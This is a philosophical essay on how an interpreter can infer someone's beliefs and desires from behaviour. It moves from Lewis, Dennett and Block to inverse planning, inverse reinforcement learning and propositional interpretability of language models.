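To tell a mistaken belief from a difference in values, the interpreter can correct the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. If Karl goes home when he learns that there is no prize, he was mistaken about the means to something they both value. If he is convinced and carries on counting, the prize was not his reason. One test is seldom enough, because he may not believe her, or he may be counting to calm his nerves. But if he carries on whether he is calm or anxious, paid or unpaid, watched or alone, it is unreasonable to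 deny that he simply wants to count grass. To maintain that he shares her values, the interpreter would have to ascribe beliefs to him without evidence.

Piper argues that the whole scheme of beliefs and desires is parochial. *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* cites as evidence Kit Roberts's field research among the Tabwa, an African people. Piper reports that when observers asked what someone wanted, the Tabwa usually gave elaborate descriptions of what normally happens in such circumstances. When pressed, they did not understand the question. Piper suggests that Westerners find desires behind every act partly because of their languages, economic theories and political institutions.

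One could reply that the Tabwa have desires without having the concept, just as people had blood pressure before anyone measured it. Piper answers that a Tabwa man might learn to describe himself this way, but that we would only have persuaded him to adopt our view. And if every possible act counts as evidence of some desire, appealing to desires no longer explains anything.

The evidence is weak because it consists of one researcher's observations as Piper summarizes them, and people who can't answer a question about wants may still have wants. Piper's argument is a stronger objection to Lewis's claim that folk psychology is shared. If the Tabwa explain one another's behavior by what is normal, the interpreter needs a reason to apply her folk psychology to them rather than theirs to her.

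An interpreter may be able to tell whether someone weighs custom against other desires or simply follows it by looking at what he does when following it causes hardship. Suppose a fisherman gives half his catch to his uncle, as custom requires. If he gives less in years when his children are hungry, he is weighing the custom against their needs, and the interpreter can use utilities to predict how much he will give. If he gives half however hungry they are, and stops only when the custom changes, she can still say that he wants above all to do what is customary, but she could predict his behaviour just as well from the custom alone.

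## Whether behaviour can settle what is inside a mind

An interpreter who has watched the fisherman give away half his catch for thirty years knows what he will do next year, but she may still wonder whether he wants to follow custom or only acts out of habit. The same doubt arises about Karl. Lewis's interpreter knows every fact about Karl's brain, but in the 1974 paper the principles of Charity and Rationalization hardly depend on those facts. The two principles seem to imply that two people with the same history and behaviour have the same beliefs, however much their brains differ.

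### Belief as what the best interpretation ascribes

Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it, so there is no further fact inside Karl for a good interpretation to miss. The name comes from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which contrasts two pictures of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal condition that other people can only guess at. On the other, which he rather reluctantly calls interpretationism, it is more like having style or talent, and whether someone has a belief depends partly on the interests of the person asking. Dennett thought each picture was half right.

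Davidson's version covers only creatures with a language, because he thought that only speakers have beliefs. It also allows for causes inside the head. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on. If she also wants to annoy her sleeping brother, she has two reasons for the same movement, and for Davidson the one she acted on is the one that caused it. He held that every case of wanting the light on is also an event in somebody's brain. But he denied that strict laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event, because we ascribe beliefs by standards of consistency and coherence that have no place in physics. On his view, then, no neuroscientist could replace the interpreter with a table that gave the right belief for every kind of brain state.

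Dennett's version relies on prediction and doesn't require language. You could predict when an alarm clock will ring by calculating the movements of its parts, but it is easier to assume that it will work as designed. With people and animals, often the only practical method is to predict that they will do what a rational agent in their position would do. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and it is the method Stich criticized with the example of the boy at the lemonade stand. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this way is a believer, and it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation ascribes to it.

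This excludes the lectern in the room where Dennett was speaking. Saying that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there predicts nothing new, because everyone already knew that it would stay put.

The method works very well with people. An eavesdropper hears Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, ask her husband whether he is bringing his boss to dinner, and tell him to pick up some wine. The eavesdropper can predict that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. Dennett imagines Martian physicists who reach the same prediction by calculating the paths of all the particles involved. He thinks they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and voice, all with much the same effect on the market. Only someone who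 thinks about what people believe and want can see what these movements have in common.

Robert Williams, who invented Paranoid Lucy, objects to any theory on which Karl's beliefs depend on his interpreter's beliefs and projects. The interpreter's own beliefs and projects would then depend on another interpreter's, and the explanation would be circular. Dennett had already given the best answer in 1981, which is that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance but not whether it works. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* also argues for keeping the interpreter's personal interests out of the theory. Lions care about different things from us, so the correct interpretation of a lion has to follow the lion's interests, not the interpreter's.

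### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour on any subject. It works as follows:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which the second party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might give the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
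2. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

An interpreter with only the transcript would ascribe Aunt Bertha's opinions to the machine, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, so he would presumably also deny that the machine has Aunt Bertha's beliefs.

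Block requires sensible replies to anything a judge might type, because judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

The example also works for behaviour other than typing. If a creature's senses can register only a limited amount of detail, there are finitely many things it could see, hear and feel in a given time. Programmers could in principle store the movement Karl would make in response to each of them. The resulting robot would do whatever Karl would do in any situation, including situations that never arise. An interpreter therefore could not expose the robot by asking what it would have done if the forecast had been different, even though that test ruled out several bad interpretations of Karl and his umbrella.

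Block claims only that some ways of producing good behaviour don't count as intelligence. Suppose Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white in one game and black in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. He plays brilliantly in both, but the games are no evidence that he is any good at chess. Block accepts that a thinker can work differently from us. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, and whose psychology turns out to run on quite different mechanisms. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

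### How an interpretationist can answer

An interpretationist would do better to start with the machine's size than to insist that it has beliefs, since few people who know how it works will agree that it does. Block guesses that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. A smaller machine would store only one reply to each thing the judge might say, but the judge would still have 50 turns, so the programmers would have to provide for 10⁷⁵⁰ different conversations.

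Nothing we will ever meet produces its behaviour this way. Dennett explains why with a thermostat. A simple one hardly has beliefs about heat, since with different attachments it could control the speed of a train instead. Suppose engineers give it the ability to see people shivering, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel. As they add abilities, its internal workings have to become much more complicated, and it becomes hard to find any other job it could do. It soon has to deal with too many situations to have a separate mechanism for each. Brains handle such variety with a limited number of cells, so they must represent the world in some general, extendable way. Behaviour as varied as Karl's is therefore very good evidence that there is something elaborate in his head.

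Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. If having beliefs is simply behaving in a certain way, then nothing could behave that way and lack them, even in a universe with room for all those tapes. Dennett later replied that he isn't interested in definitions that have to cover every imaginable case. Magnets, for example, attract iron and have a certain internal alignment. If physicists found something that attracted iron without being aligned, explaining it would be more urgent than deciding whether to call it a magnet. He also pointed out that storing answers in advance can be intelligent, as when a navigator takes printed tables to sea. Someone who reads the transcript of Block's machine and concludes that somebody thought hard about the replies is mistaken only about who did the thinking and when.

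This argument is a good defence of interpreting people by what they do. It is a weaker defence of interpretationism, because it treats behaviour as a sign of the right internal workings, much as a fever is a sign of infection. An anthropologist need not care about the difference. But Lewis asked what makes it true that Karl believes something, and Block's example is relevant to that question however many tapes it needs.

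Dennett's view also has difficulty with believers who cannot act. A totally paralysed man stays where he is, like the lectern, and nobody needs the intentional stance to predict that, but he may have as many beliefs as anyone else. Dennett can say that the man would act on them if he recovered, but this makes the man's beliefs depend on what is still intact inside him.

### Beliefs as inner states

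Lewis discussed a totally paralysed man in his first publication, in 1966. On his view, the man is in pain if he is in the physical state that typically plays the role of pain in human beings, even though it can't make him wince. In a 1974 letter that Elliott cites, Lewis makes the same point about a brain removed from its body. He argues that unless "typically" refers to what happens in creatures of that kind, his theory can't allow for the brain's experiences any more than behaviourism can.

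Many philosophers have classed Lewis as an interpretationist because of the 1974 paper, but Elliott calls this a myth. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis describes himself as "a robust realist about beliefs and desires", meaning that he takes them to be inner states that cause behaviour. Folk psychology specifies the role a state must play to count as a certain belief. The facts about human brains determine which state plays that role, and Karl has the belief if he is in that state.

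Elliott explains Lewis's view with a comparison to temperature. We assign numbers to temperatures because the order of the numbers matches the order from cold to hot, which makes it easy to keep track of what heats what, even though nothing in a warm room contains the number 20. Similarly, an interpreter labels a state of Karl's brain "0.6 confident of rain" because dark clouds tend to cause it and it tends to make him take his umbrella. The label records the state's place among causes and effects, so the view doesn't imply that a scanner would find sentences in Karl's head.

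On Lewis's theory, whether Block's machine has beliefs depends on what is inside it, but the answer isn't obvious. Throughout the conversation, the machine is in some state that earlier sentences have caused and that will cause sensible replies to later ones. Lewis was willing to treat a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as one big state, so he can't dismiss the machine just because it has no separate state for each of Aunt Bertha's opinions. He could perhaps object that it goes straight from what the judge types to a stored reply, with nothing in between that works like an experience or an intention.

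### The calculator and the fool

By 1991 Lewis thought that *Radical Interpretation* was "too behaviouristic". He explained in *Reduction of Mind* that he had conceded too much to Davidson for the sake of common ground. He had already called it "unduly individualistic" in the postscripts to its 1983 reprint in *Philosophical Papers*. The two complaints are connected, because if Karl's beliefs are whatever best explains his own behaviour, he cannot have a belief that has stopped affecting his behaviour in the usual way.

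Lewis's example of the defective Texas Instruments 58C, which still has 6099241494 in its register, allows for beliefs that lack their usual causes and effects. In most people, a certain brain state, F, follows failure and ridicule and makes them reluctant to speak up, so F is the belief that one is a fool. Karl is also in state F, but in him it followed a year of praise, and he talks as freely as ever. An interpreter who studied only Karl would say that he thinks well of himself, but according to Lewis, he believes that he is a fool.

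Lewis reaches this result by comparing schemes that assign attitudes to people according to their physical states. The best scheme makes the most sense of everybody, including people as they would have been in other circumstances. Suppose a physical state F plays its usual role in 99 people out of 100.

| How the scheme interprets F | The other 99 people | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a fool" in everyone | fits | doesn't fit |
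| "I am a success" in everyone | doesn't fit | fits |
| "I am a fool", except in people with Karl's abnormality | fits | fits |

The first scheme beats the second, but the third beats both, and on the third Karl doesn't believe that he is a fool. Lewis seems to allow schemes like the third when he first says that a scheme may take account of a person's total physical state, which would include the abnormality. But he then excludes them in a brief parenthesis, where he says that a scheme should identify attitudes with physical states, which may be only parts of the total state. F is then the same belief in everyone who has it, just as engineers use the same manual for a faulty calculator as for a working one.

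Lewis presents this as a compromise between two intuitions. It seems possible for a mental state to occasionally lack its usual causes and effects. It also seems that what Karl believes depends only on what is going on in Karl. Lewis can't fully respect both. F is entirely inside Karl, but it counts as the belief that he is a fool partly because of its role in other people. A perfect double of Karl, born into a population where F usually played a different role, might not have that belief. So when Lewis asked in 1974 how the physical facts about Karl settle what he believes, he left out relevant facts about other people.

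### Which kind is Karl's?

The repair depends on what kind Karl belongs to, and there may be no answer to that question. Suppose a factory turns out 500 calculators with two wires crossed, so that the state that normally stores 6099241494 works in them as if it stored some other number. The register contains 6099241494 if they are defective 58Cs, but the other number if they are a small model of their own.

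Karl could be in a similar position. Perhaps he shares a rare brain condition with a few thousand others, in whom F typically plays the role of the belief that one is tired. He then believes that he is a fool if we classify him as a human being, and that he is tired if we classify him as someone with the condition. Lewis accepts that the criteria for choosing a kind may give no definite answer in hard cases like this, which would leave Karl's beliefs indeterminate. He suggests that we could speak of Karl as having only the attitudes on which the competing schemes agree, and so neither belief, or "more daringly" as having every attitude that any of the schemes ascribes to him, and so both.

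This drawback seems tolerable because the conditions are rare. The repair helps less with a creature that is the only one of its kind. Lewis says that his 1974 question would have been the right one if Karl were unique. The interpreter could still compare the creature's states at different times and ask what effects they would have had in other circumstances. But she could not appeal to the normal role of a state in other creatures of the same kind, so she could not recognize a creature whose beliefs had never had their normal effects.

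### Does charity presuppose perception?

Lewis also has to explain where Karl's evidence comes from. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter ascribes to Karl the beliefs that his evidence supports. But his evidence is what he sees and hears, and seeing that a plate is round already involves being in a mental state that represents the plate. If the theory takes such states for granted, it explains some mental states in terms of others.

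Adam Pautz, whom Elliott quotes, concludes that something other than Karl's beliefs, such as the causes of his experiences in the world around him, must determine what those experiences represent. The theory would then have two stages. The first would give Karl's experiences their content, which Pautz calls "source intentionality", and the second would use charity to work out his beliefs. Williams's theory has this structure, and its first stage also settles the agent's options, as the case of the option-fatalist showed.

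Elliott replies, as he did to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, that Lewis defines all these states together. This need not be circular. The equation x + y = 10 leaves both numbers open, but if we also know x − y = 2, then x is 6 and y is 4, and we didn't have to find either number first.

Even if the interpreter knew what caused Karl's experiences, she could not tell from that alone what they represent. When he looks at a plate, the plate affects the light, the light affects his retina, and his retina affects his brain. All of these cause his experience, so she needs a reason to say that he sees the plate and not the light. As with seeing something white, the beliefs that follow help her decide. Karl concludes that this is the same plate he saw a minute ago, and he puts his toast on it.

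One might worry that if everything is open at once, the interpreter can make up whatever story she likes. Suppose there is a cup on Karl's left, he wants it, and his arm moves left. She could try swapping left and right in every mental state that leads to the movement.

| What happens | Ordinary interpretation | Mirror interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The cup on his left causes a first state | he sees a cup on his left | he sees a cup on his right |
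| The first state causes a second | he believes it is on his left | he believes it is on his right |
| The second state causes a third | he intends to reach left | he intends to reach right |
| The third state moves his arm left | he does what he intended | he does the opposite |

Both interpretations make Karl's beliefs and intentions equally sensible, since in each he believes what he sees and intends what would get him the cup. The mirror interpretation goes wrong in how it connects his mental states to the cup and to his arm. A state that things on the left typically cause is a poor candidate for seeing something on the right, and an intention to reach right should typically move the arm right. The interpreter can observe the cup and the arm without knowing anything about Karl's mind, and together these observations rule out the mirror interpretation.

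So the charge of circularity fails, though Lewis never worked out the full account of perception his theory needs. Elliott admits this and adds that nobody else has one either. The reply will also not persuade philosophers who think that what an experience represents depends on what it is like to have it. They would say that no description of causes and effects captures what it is like to see something round. If they are right, the interpreter could know what typically causes a state in Karl, and what it makes him believe and do, without knowing what he sees.

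## Algorithms that infer beliefs and goals from behaviour

Lewis never worked out how an interpreter gets from the light that reaches Karl to what Karl sees. This is easy in a simple enough world. If Karl is a marker on a map of streets and buildings, he sees whatever no building hides from him. Cognitive scientists have used worlds like this to write programs that infer an agent's probable beliefs and desires from its movements. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) gave an early version of this method in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. A planning program works out what to do from a set of beliefs and desires. Inverse planning reverses this process, inferring the beliefs and desires from what the agent did.

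### From a walk to a belief

An inverse planning program goes through four steps:

1. It lists the combinations of belief and desire that Karl might have and gives each a prior probability.
2. For each combination, it works out what Karl would see on his way and how he would revise his beliefs by conditionalization.
3. For each combination, it calculates how probable his movements would be if he acted nearly optimally.
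4. It uses Bayes' rule to find how probable each combination is, given his movements.

In symbols, the last step is:

P(belief, desire | movements) = P(movements | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire) ÷ P(movements)

Here, "nearly optimally" means that the probability that Karl chooses an act is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably he picks the best option. He chooses at random if β is 0 and almost always picks the best option if β is very large.

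Suppose Karl leaves his office at lunchtime. A café is one minute to the left, and a noodle shop is one minute to the right, round a corner. The noodle shop is closed today, but he can't see that from the office door. He turns right. A meal is worth 10 to him at the place he prefers and 6 at the other, and each minute of walking subtracts 1. If he goes to the noodle shop and then wants the café, he has to walk two minutes back to it.

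If he prefers noodles and is 0.9 confident that the shop is open, turning right is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4 and turning left is worth 5. With β = 1, he turns right with probability 0.97. If he prefers the café, turning right is worth 7 whatever he believes, because he would come back anyway, and turning left is worth 9, so he turns right with probability 0.12.

| Karl's desire and his confidence that the shop is open | Prior | Probability of turning right | Probability after he turns right |
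|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers noodles, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Prefers noodles, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Prefers the café, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Prefers the café, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The interpreter can now be 87 per cent sure that Karl prefers noodles and 93 per cent sure that he expects the shop, which is closed, to be open.

The interpreter applies improved charity in the first two steps. She knows that the shop is closed, but she asks what she would have believed at Karl's office door if she had found the shop open nearly every time she passed, so the table gives a total prior of 0.8 to his expecting it to be open. When he turns the corner and sees the shutters, she assumes that he changes his mind, as she would. The third step is rationalization, which favours the beliefs and desires that make his walk sensible. Bayes' rule also provides a way to weigh the two principles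 against each other, which Lewis never specified, though the result depends on the priors.

Simple charity does badly here. An interpreter who insisted that Karl's beliefs were true would assume he was certain that the shop was closed. Turning right would then be a slip with a probability of 0.12 whether he preferred noodles or the café, so she would learn nothing about what he likes.

### The food-truck study

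Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people interpret one another in this way. They showed 16 people from an MIT subject pool animations of a hungry student. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them from the student's office. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although it never appeared.

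For each animation, participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start about the hidden spot. The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of their own model and three rivals. One, TrueBelief, assumes that the student always knows where the trucks are. Another, NoCost, assumes that he doesn't mind how far he walks. The third, MotionHeuristic, leaves out mental states and predicts the ratings directly from his movements, such as whether he walks towards a truck.

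In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw an agent's path through some hallways but not the three food carts he was looking for. They knew his order of preference and judged where each cart was. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
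|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief implements simple charity as a program. It can't represent false beliefs, so it was bound to fail at inferring beliefs, but it also did worse at inferring desires. A student who knew that the Mexican truck was missing would have no reason to go and look for it, so the model can't explain his detour by a taste for Mexican food.

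MotionHeuristic predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but its predictions mostly fell into two clusters, and its weights had to be fitted separately for each experiment. The belief ratings alone would be weak evidence that people reason about minds when they watch someone walk, so the argument depends on the results in the other two columns.

The student was a triangle on a screen, so there was no fact about what he believed, and the study can't show that inverse planning infers beliefs correctly. But the study supplies some of the evidence that Ravenscroft thought Lewis lacked, since its participants ascribed beliefs and desires much as Charity and Rationalization require. However, Baker and colleagues left out five animations in which no rational agent would have moved as the student did. They also suggest that people may expect others to plan well in areas where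 others don't, and that this could be why experiments on irrational choice are so striking.

### More recent programs

The number of possible beliefs grows very fast once there are more than a few places to look. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) reduces the problem by keeping a separate set of probabilities for each object's location. At the start, the agent treats every location as possible. Like Lewis's interpreter with the coin under the cup, the program doesn't assume that anyone knows what is inside a closed cupboard.

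Researchers now also give such programs questions that require them to infer a person's goals and beliefs together. In a typical case from the benchmark *MMToM-QA* (2024), someone walks past a container, searches elsewhere without success, and doesn't go back to the container. If she is looking for a wine glass, she presumably doesn't think there is one in the container. If we knew that she thought there was one there, we should conclude that she was looking for something else.

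The observer may not know where things are either, so the formula in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) calculates the probability of each combination of goal and beliefs by summing over every way the world might be. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes the observer as inverting her own way of choosing actions, which is close to Goldman's idea that we understand people by simulating them.

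All these programs explain an agent's actions by that agent's own goals. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who walk together to a Mexican food truck. A standard program would infer that each wanted several dishes and that sharing was an efficient way to get them. The new model includes their relationship among the possible explanations for their choice.

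### Learning what someone wants

Many computer scientists have studied the narrower question of what someone wants, assuming that person knows how the world works. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can, and a programmer supplies the reward function, which plays the part of utility. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed the reverse, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes an expert and infers a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour a good choice. Inferring the expert's aims might let the program act well even when circumstances change and copying the expert would fail.

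In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this work and a parallel tradition in economics. The largest application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. This version of simple charity is tempting because it removes most of the unknowns that would otherwise have to be inferred from behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of a world with ten states and two possible actions in each. Behaviour supplies 10 independent numbers, but the agent's rewards, beliefs and degree of patience add up to 211 unknowns, 200 of which are beliefs.

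A researcher who already knows what someone wants can infer their beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust mention a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server cares only about winning the game. They could then use the direction of the serves to infer how the players thought direction affected their chances of winning.

Even if Karl's beliefs are all true, his behaviour may fit several reward functions. Suppose he takes a bus to the station and then a train to work. A program could ascribe to him a pleasure worth 4 in boarding the bus and a displeasure worth 4 in leaving the station. As long as the bus always goes to the station and he never ends his journey there, the two cancel out, and he behaves as if he cared about neither. If the company reroutes the bus straight to his office, nothing cancels the ascribed pleasure. The program will then predict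 that he takes the bus even on a day when he would slightly rather walk.

Watching Karl after the change would expose the mistake. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to identify the rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives algorithms for choosing the environments, with guarantees on how many demonstrations the expert must provide. In Karl's case, the algorithm would choose which forecasts to show him and then observe whether he takes his umbrella. But these results assume that the expert is nearly rational and makes only random slips.

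### Allowing for mistakes

People often repeat the same mistake. If someone smokes every day and wishes she could stop, a program that allows only for random mistakes will infer that she wants to smoke. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) therefore use a program that also allows for false beliefs and temptation.

They represent temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how strongly the agent discounts the future. If k is 1 and d is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the agent prefers $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait the extra day for the $110, until day 30 arrives and he prefers the $100.

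In one test, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On his way to the café, he takes a detour that avoids the doughnut shop. A program that doesn't model temptation infers that he prefers doughnuts. The program of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, because the detour makes sense if he expects to give in to temptation when he passes the doughnut shop. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent agreed that he prefers the café. Both figures are close to a half, which seems reasonable with so little evidence.

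The detour has another explanation. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the agent may have been heading there, believing it was open, and then settled for the café. When people wrote their own explanations of such a case, they mentioned false beliefs more often than temptation, and the program's ranking was similar. As in the food-truck study, the program was judged by how well it matched what other people would say. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

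In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used a more practical test, whether the inferred beliefs could help anyone. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The researchers knew where each player was meant to land, so they held the desire fixed and looked for the laws of motion that would have made the player's moves nearly optimal. The laws that fit best were those of a game that ran more slowly than the real one.

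Their software then replaced each command with the one whose real effect was closest to what the player apparently expected. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the inferred laws were useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed them. Someone who understood gravity perfectly but had slow reactions might play much the same way. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know how a system works and still plan with a simplified picture of it, because the full picture is too complex to think through.

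The method also needs extra data or assumptions to avoid absurd answers. With data from only one task, the program can explain everything a player does by ascribing to him the belief that every button leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues prevented this by using several tasks, and in some experiments by assuming that the player's beliefs are fairly close to the truth, which is a weak form of simple charity. In a simulated task, they also tested a rival method that infers rewards and beliefs at the same time, which did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

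### Rational, perverse or indifferent

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is much more general. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and limitations. They ask which combinations of planner and reward would produce exactly the behaviour we observe.

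Any reward function can explain a given behaviour, because for each reward function there is some planner that turns it into that behaviour. The table gives four explanations of why Karl always chooses noodles over the café.

| Karl's planner | Value of noodles | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best option | 10 | 6 |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst option | −10 | −6 |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed list of what to do | 0 | 0 |
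| Greedy: picks whatever pays most at once | 1, because he does choose noodles | 0, because he doesn't |

A friend who wanted to please Karl would bring him noodles if he were rational, keep them away from him if he were anti-rational, and not bother if he were indifferent. These interpretations vary how rational Karl is, whereas the umbrella twin example kept him rational and varied his beliefs and desires. More observation wouldn't show which interpretation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that we know what Karl would do in every situation. An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either, because for any course of action it might take, there is some reward function on which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

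When rival explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning a rational Karl into an anti-rational one takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the rewards, so the programs are almost equally long. The indifferent Karl also has a short description, because once a program can generate his behaviour, adding that he wants nothing takes only a few more symbols.

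They also argue that the sensible interpretation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify Karl's biases. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible interpretation must include the strength of this effect on Karl for each good. If Karl is indifferent, he has no biases to specify, because nothing he does could be a mistake.

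This last part is a conjecture. Each degenerate interpretation contains a program that generates Karl's behaviour, and the shortest such program may work by giving him wants and somewhat faulty reasoning. If so, the sensible interpretation would be the shortest, and the others would be a few symbols longer. But a difference that small could depend on which computer language we use, and it is a weak basis for deciding whether Karl likes noodles.

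### Which assumptions to add

The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* responds to the objection that the same argument would apply to physics, since physicists can also add pairs of minus signs to their theories. It argues that this is harmless in physics, because if two theories make all the same predictions, physicists can use either. But two accounts of Karl's preferences can agree about everything he will do and still disagree about what would be good for him.

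A comment on another post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, compares the reversed signs to a choice of temperature scale. We could give hotter things lower numbers, and nothing about heat would change. In the same way, −10 could be just another label for what Karl pursues. The comparison holds as long as we keep the planner and the rewards together, but not when someone builds an assistant that takes the rewards without the planner and tries to maximize them.

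Lewis could reject the anti-rational Karl more quickly. He defines a desire as a state that tends to make people do what they think will satisfy it, so a state that reliably led Karl to noodles would not be an aversion to noodles. Armstrong and Mindermann need not disagree. They point out that people constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often reach the same verdict, so people must share assumptions that go beyond the observed behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions", and Lewis's principles look like a partial list of them. A program needs another source for these assumptions, because no amount of observed behaviour implies them.

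With the right assumption about the planner, even irrational behaviour can reveal preferences. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues that someone who knew how people behave and how they fall short of rationality could deduce what they prefer. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows that mistakes can even make this easier. A perfectly rational Karl chooses noodles every time, whether he likes them slightly more than the café's food or much more. If he slips at the rate in the lunch example, he chooses noodles 73 per cent of the time when they are better by 1 and 98 per cent of the time when they are better by 4, so the frequency of his slips reveals how strong his preference is.

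Researchers can learn how someone plans by watching him pursue a goal they already know, as Reddy and colleagues did with the flags. But they knew the goal only because they had set it and assumed that the players accepted it. If a player had secretly enjoyed crashing, they would have wrongly inferred that he had very strange beliefs about gravity.

We can easily assume that people don't enjoy crashing, but folk psychology helps less with ordinary biases. Suppose Karl writes down the last two digits of his telephone number, 94, and then pays twice his usual price for a box of chocolates. The number may have misled him about what the chocolates were worth to him, or he may have wanted them more that day. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and that the same person may change her mind after hearing an argument. Asking Karl may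 not settle which explanation is right either, because people's accounts of their values can depend on the order of the questions.

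## What a language model's outputs reveal about its beliefs and goals

Researchers can question a language model in ways that nobody could question Karl. They can ask it the same question a thousand times from exactly the same starting point, or change one line of what it has read and see whether its answer changes. A language model is a program that reads text and assigns probabilities to the possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text and then adjust it to give useful answers. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. As the model reads, it uses its weights to compute temporary numbers called activations, which determine the probabilities of the next token.

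### Karl as a computer program

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, restates Lewis's problem for AI systems. Lewis's interpreter starts from the physical facts about Karl. In Chalmers's version, she starts from the computational facts about an AI system, including its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and must work out what it believes and wants. Lewis didn't regard his version as a practical task, because nobody knows that much about a brain. Engineers do know nearly all the computational facts about an AI system, and they can rerun it to see what it would have done in other circumstances.

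Chalmers hopes for a "thought log", a running list of the system's attitudes. His example log, for a chess player, records the goal of winning, a 0.8 degree of belief that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A list of active concepts would not be enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. If the system represents an earthquake, it may believe that one has happened or want one to happen.

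Many philosophers doubt that AI systems have minds, and so doubt that they have beliefs. Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining a broader class of attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has such attitudes, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70.

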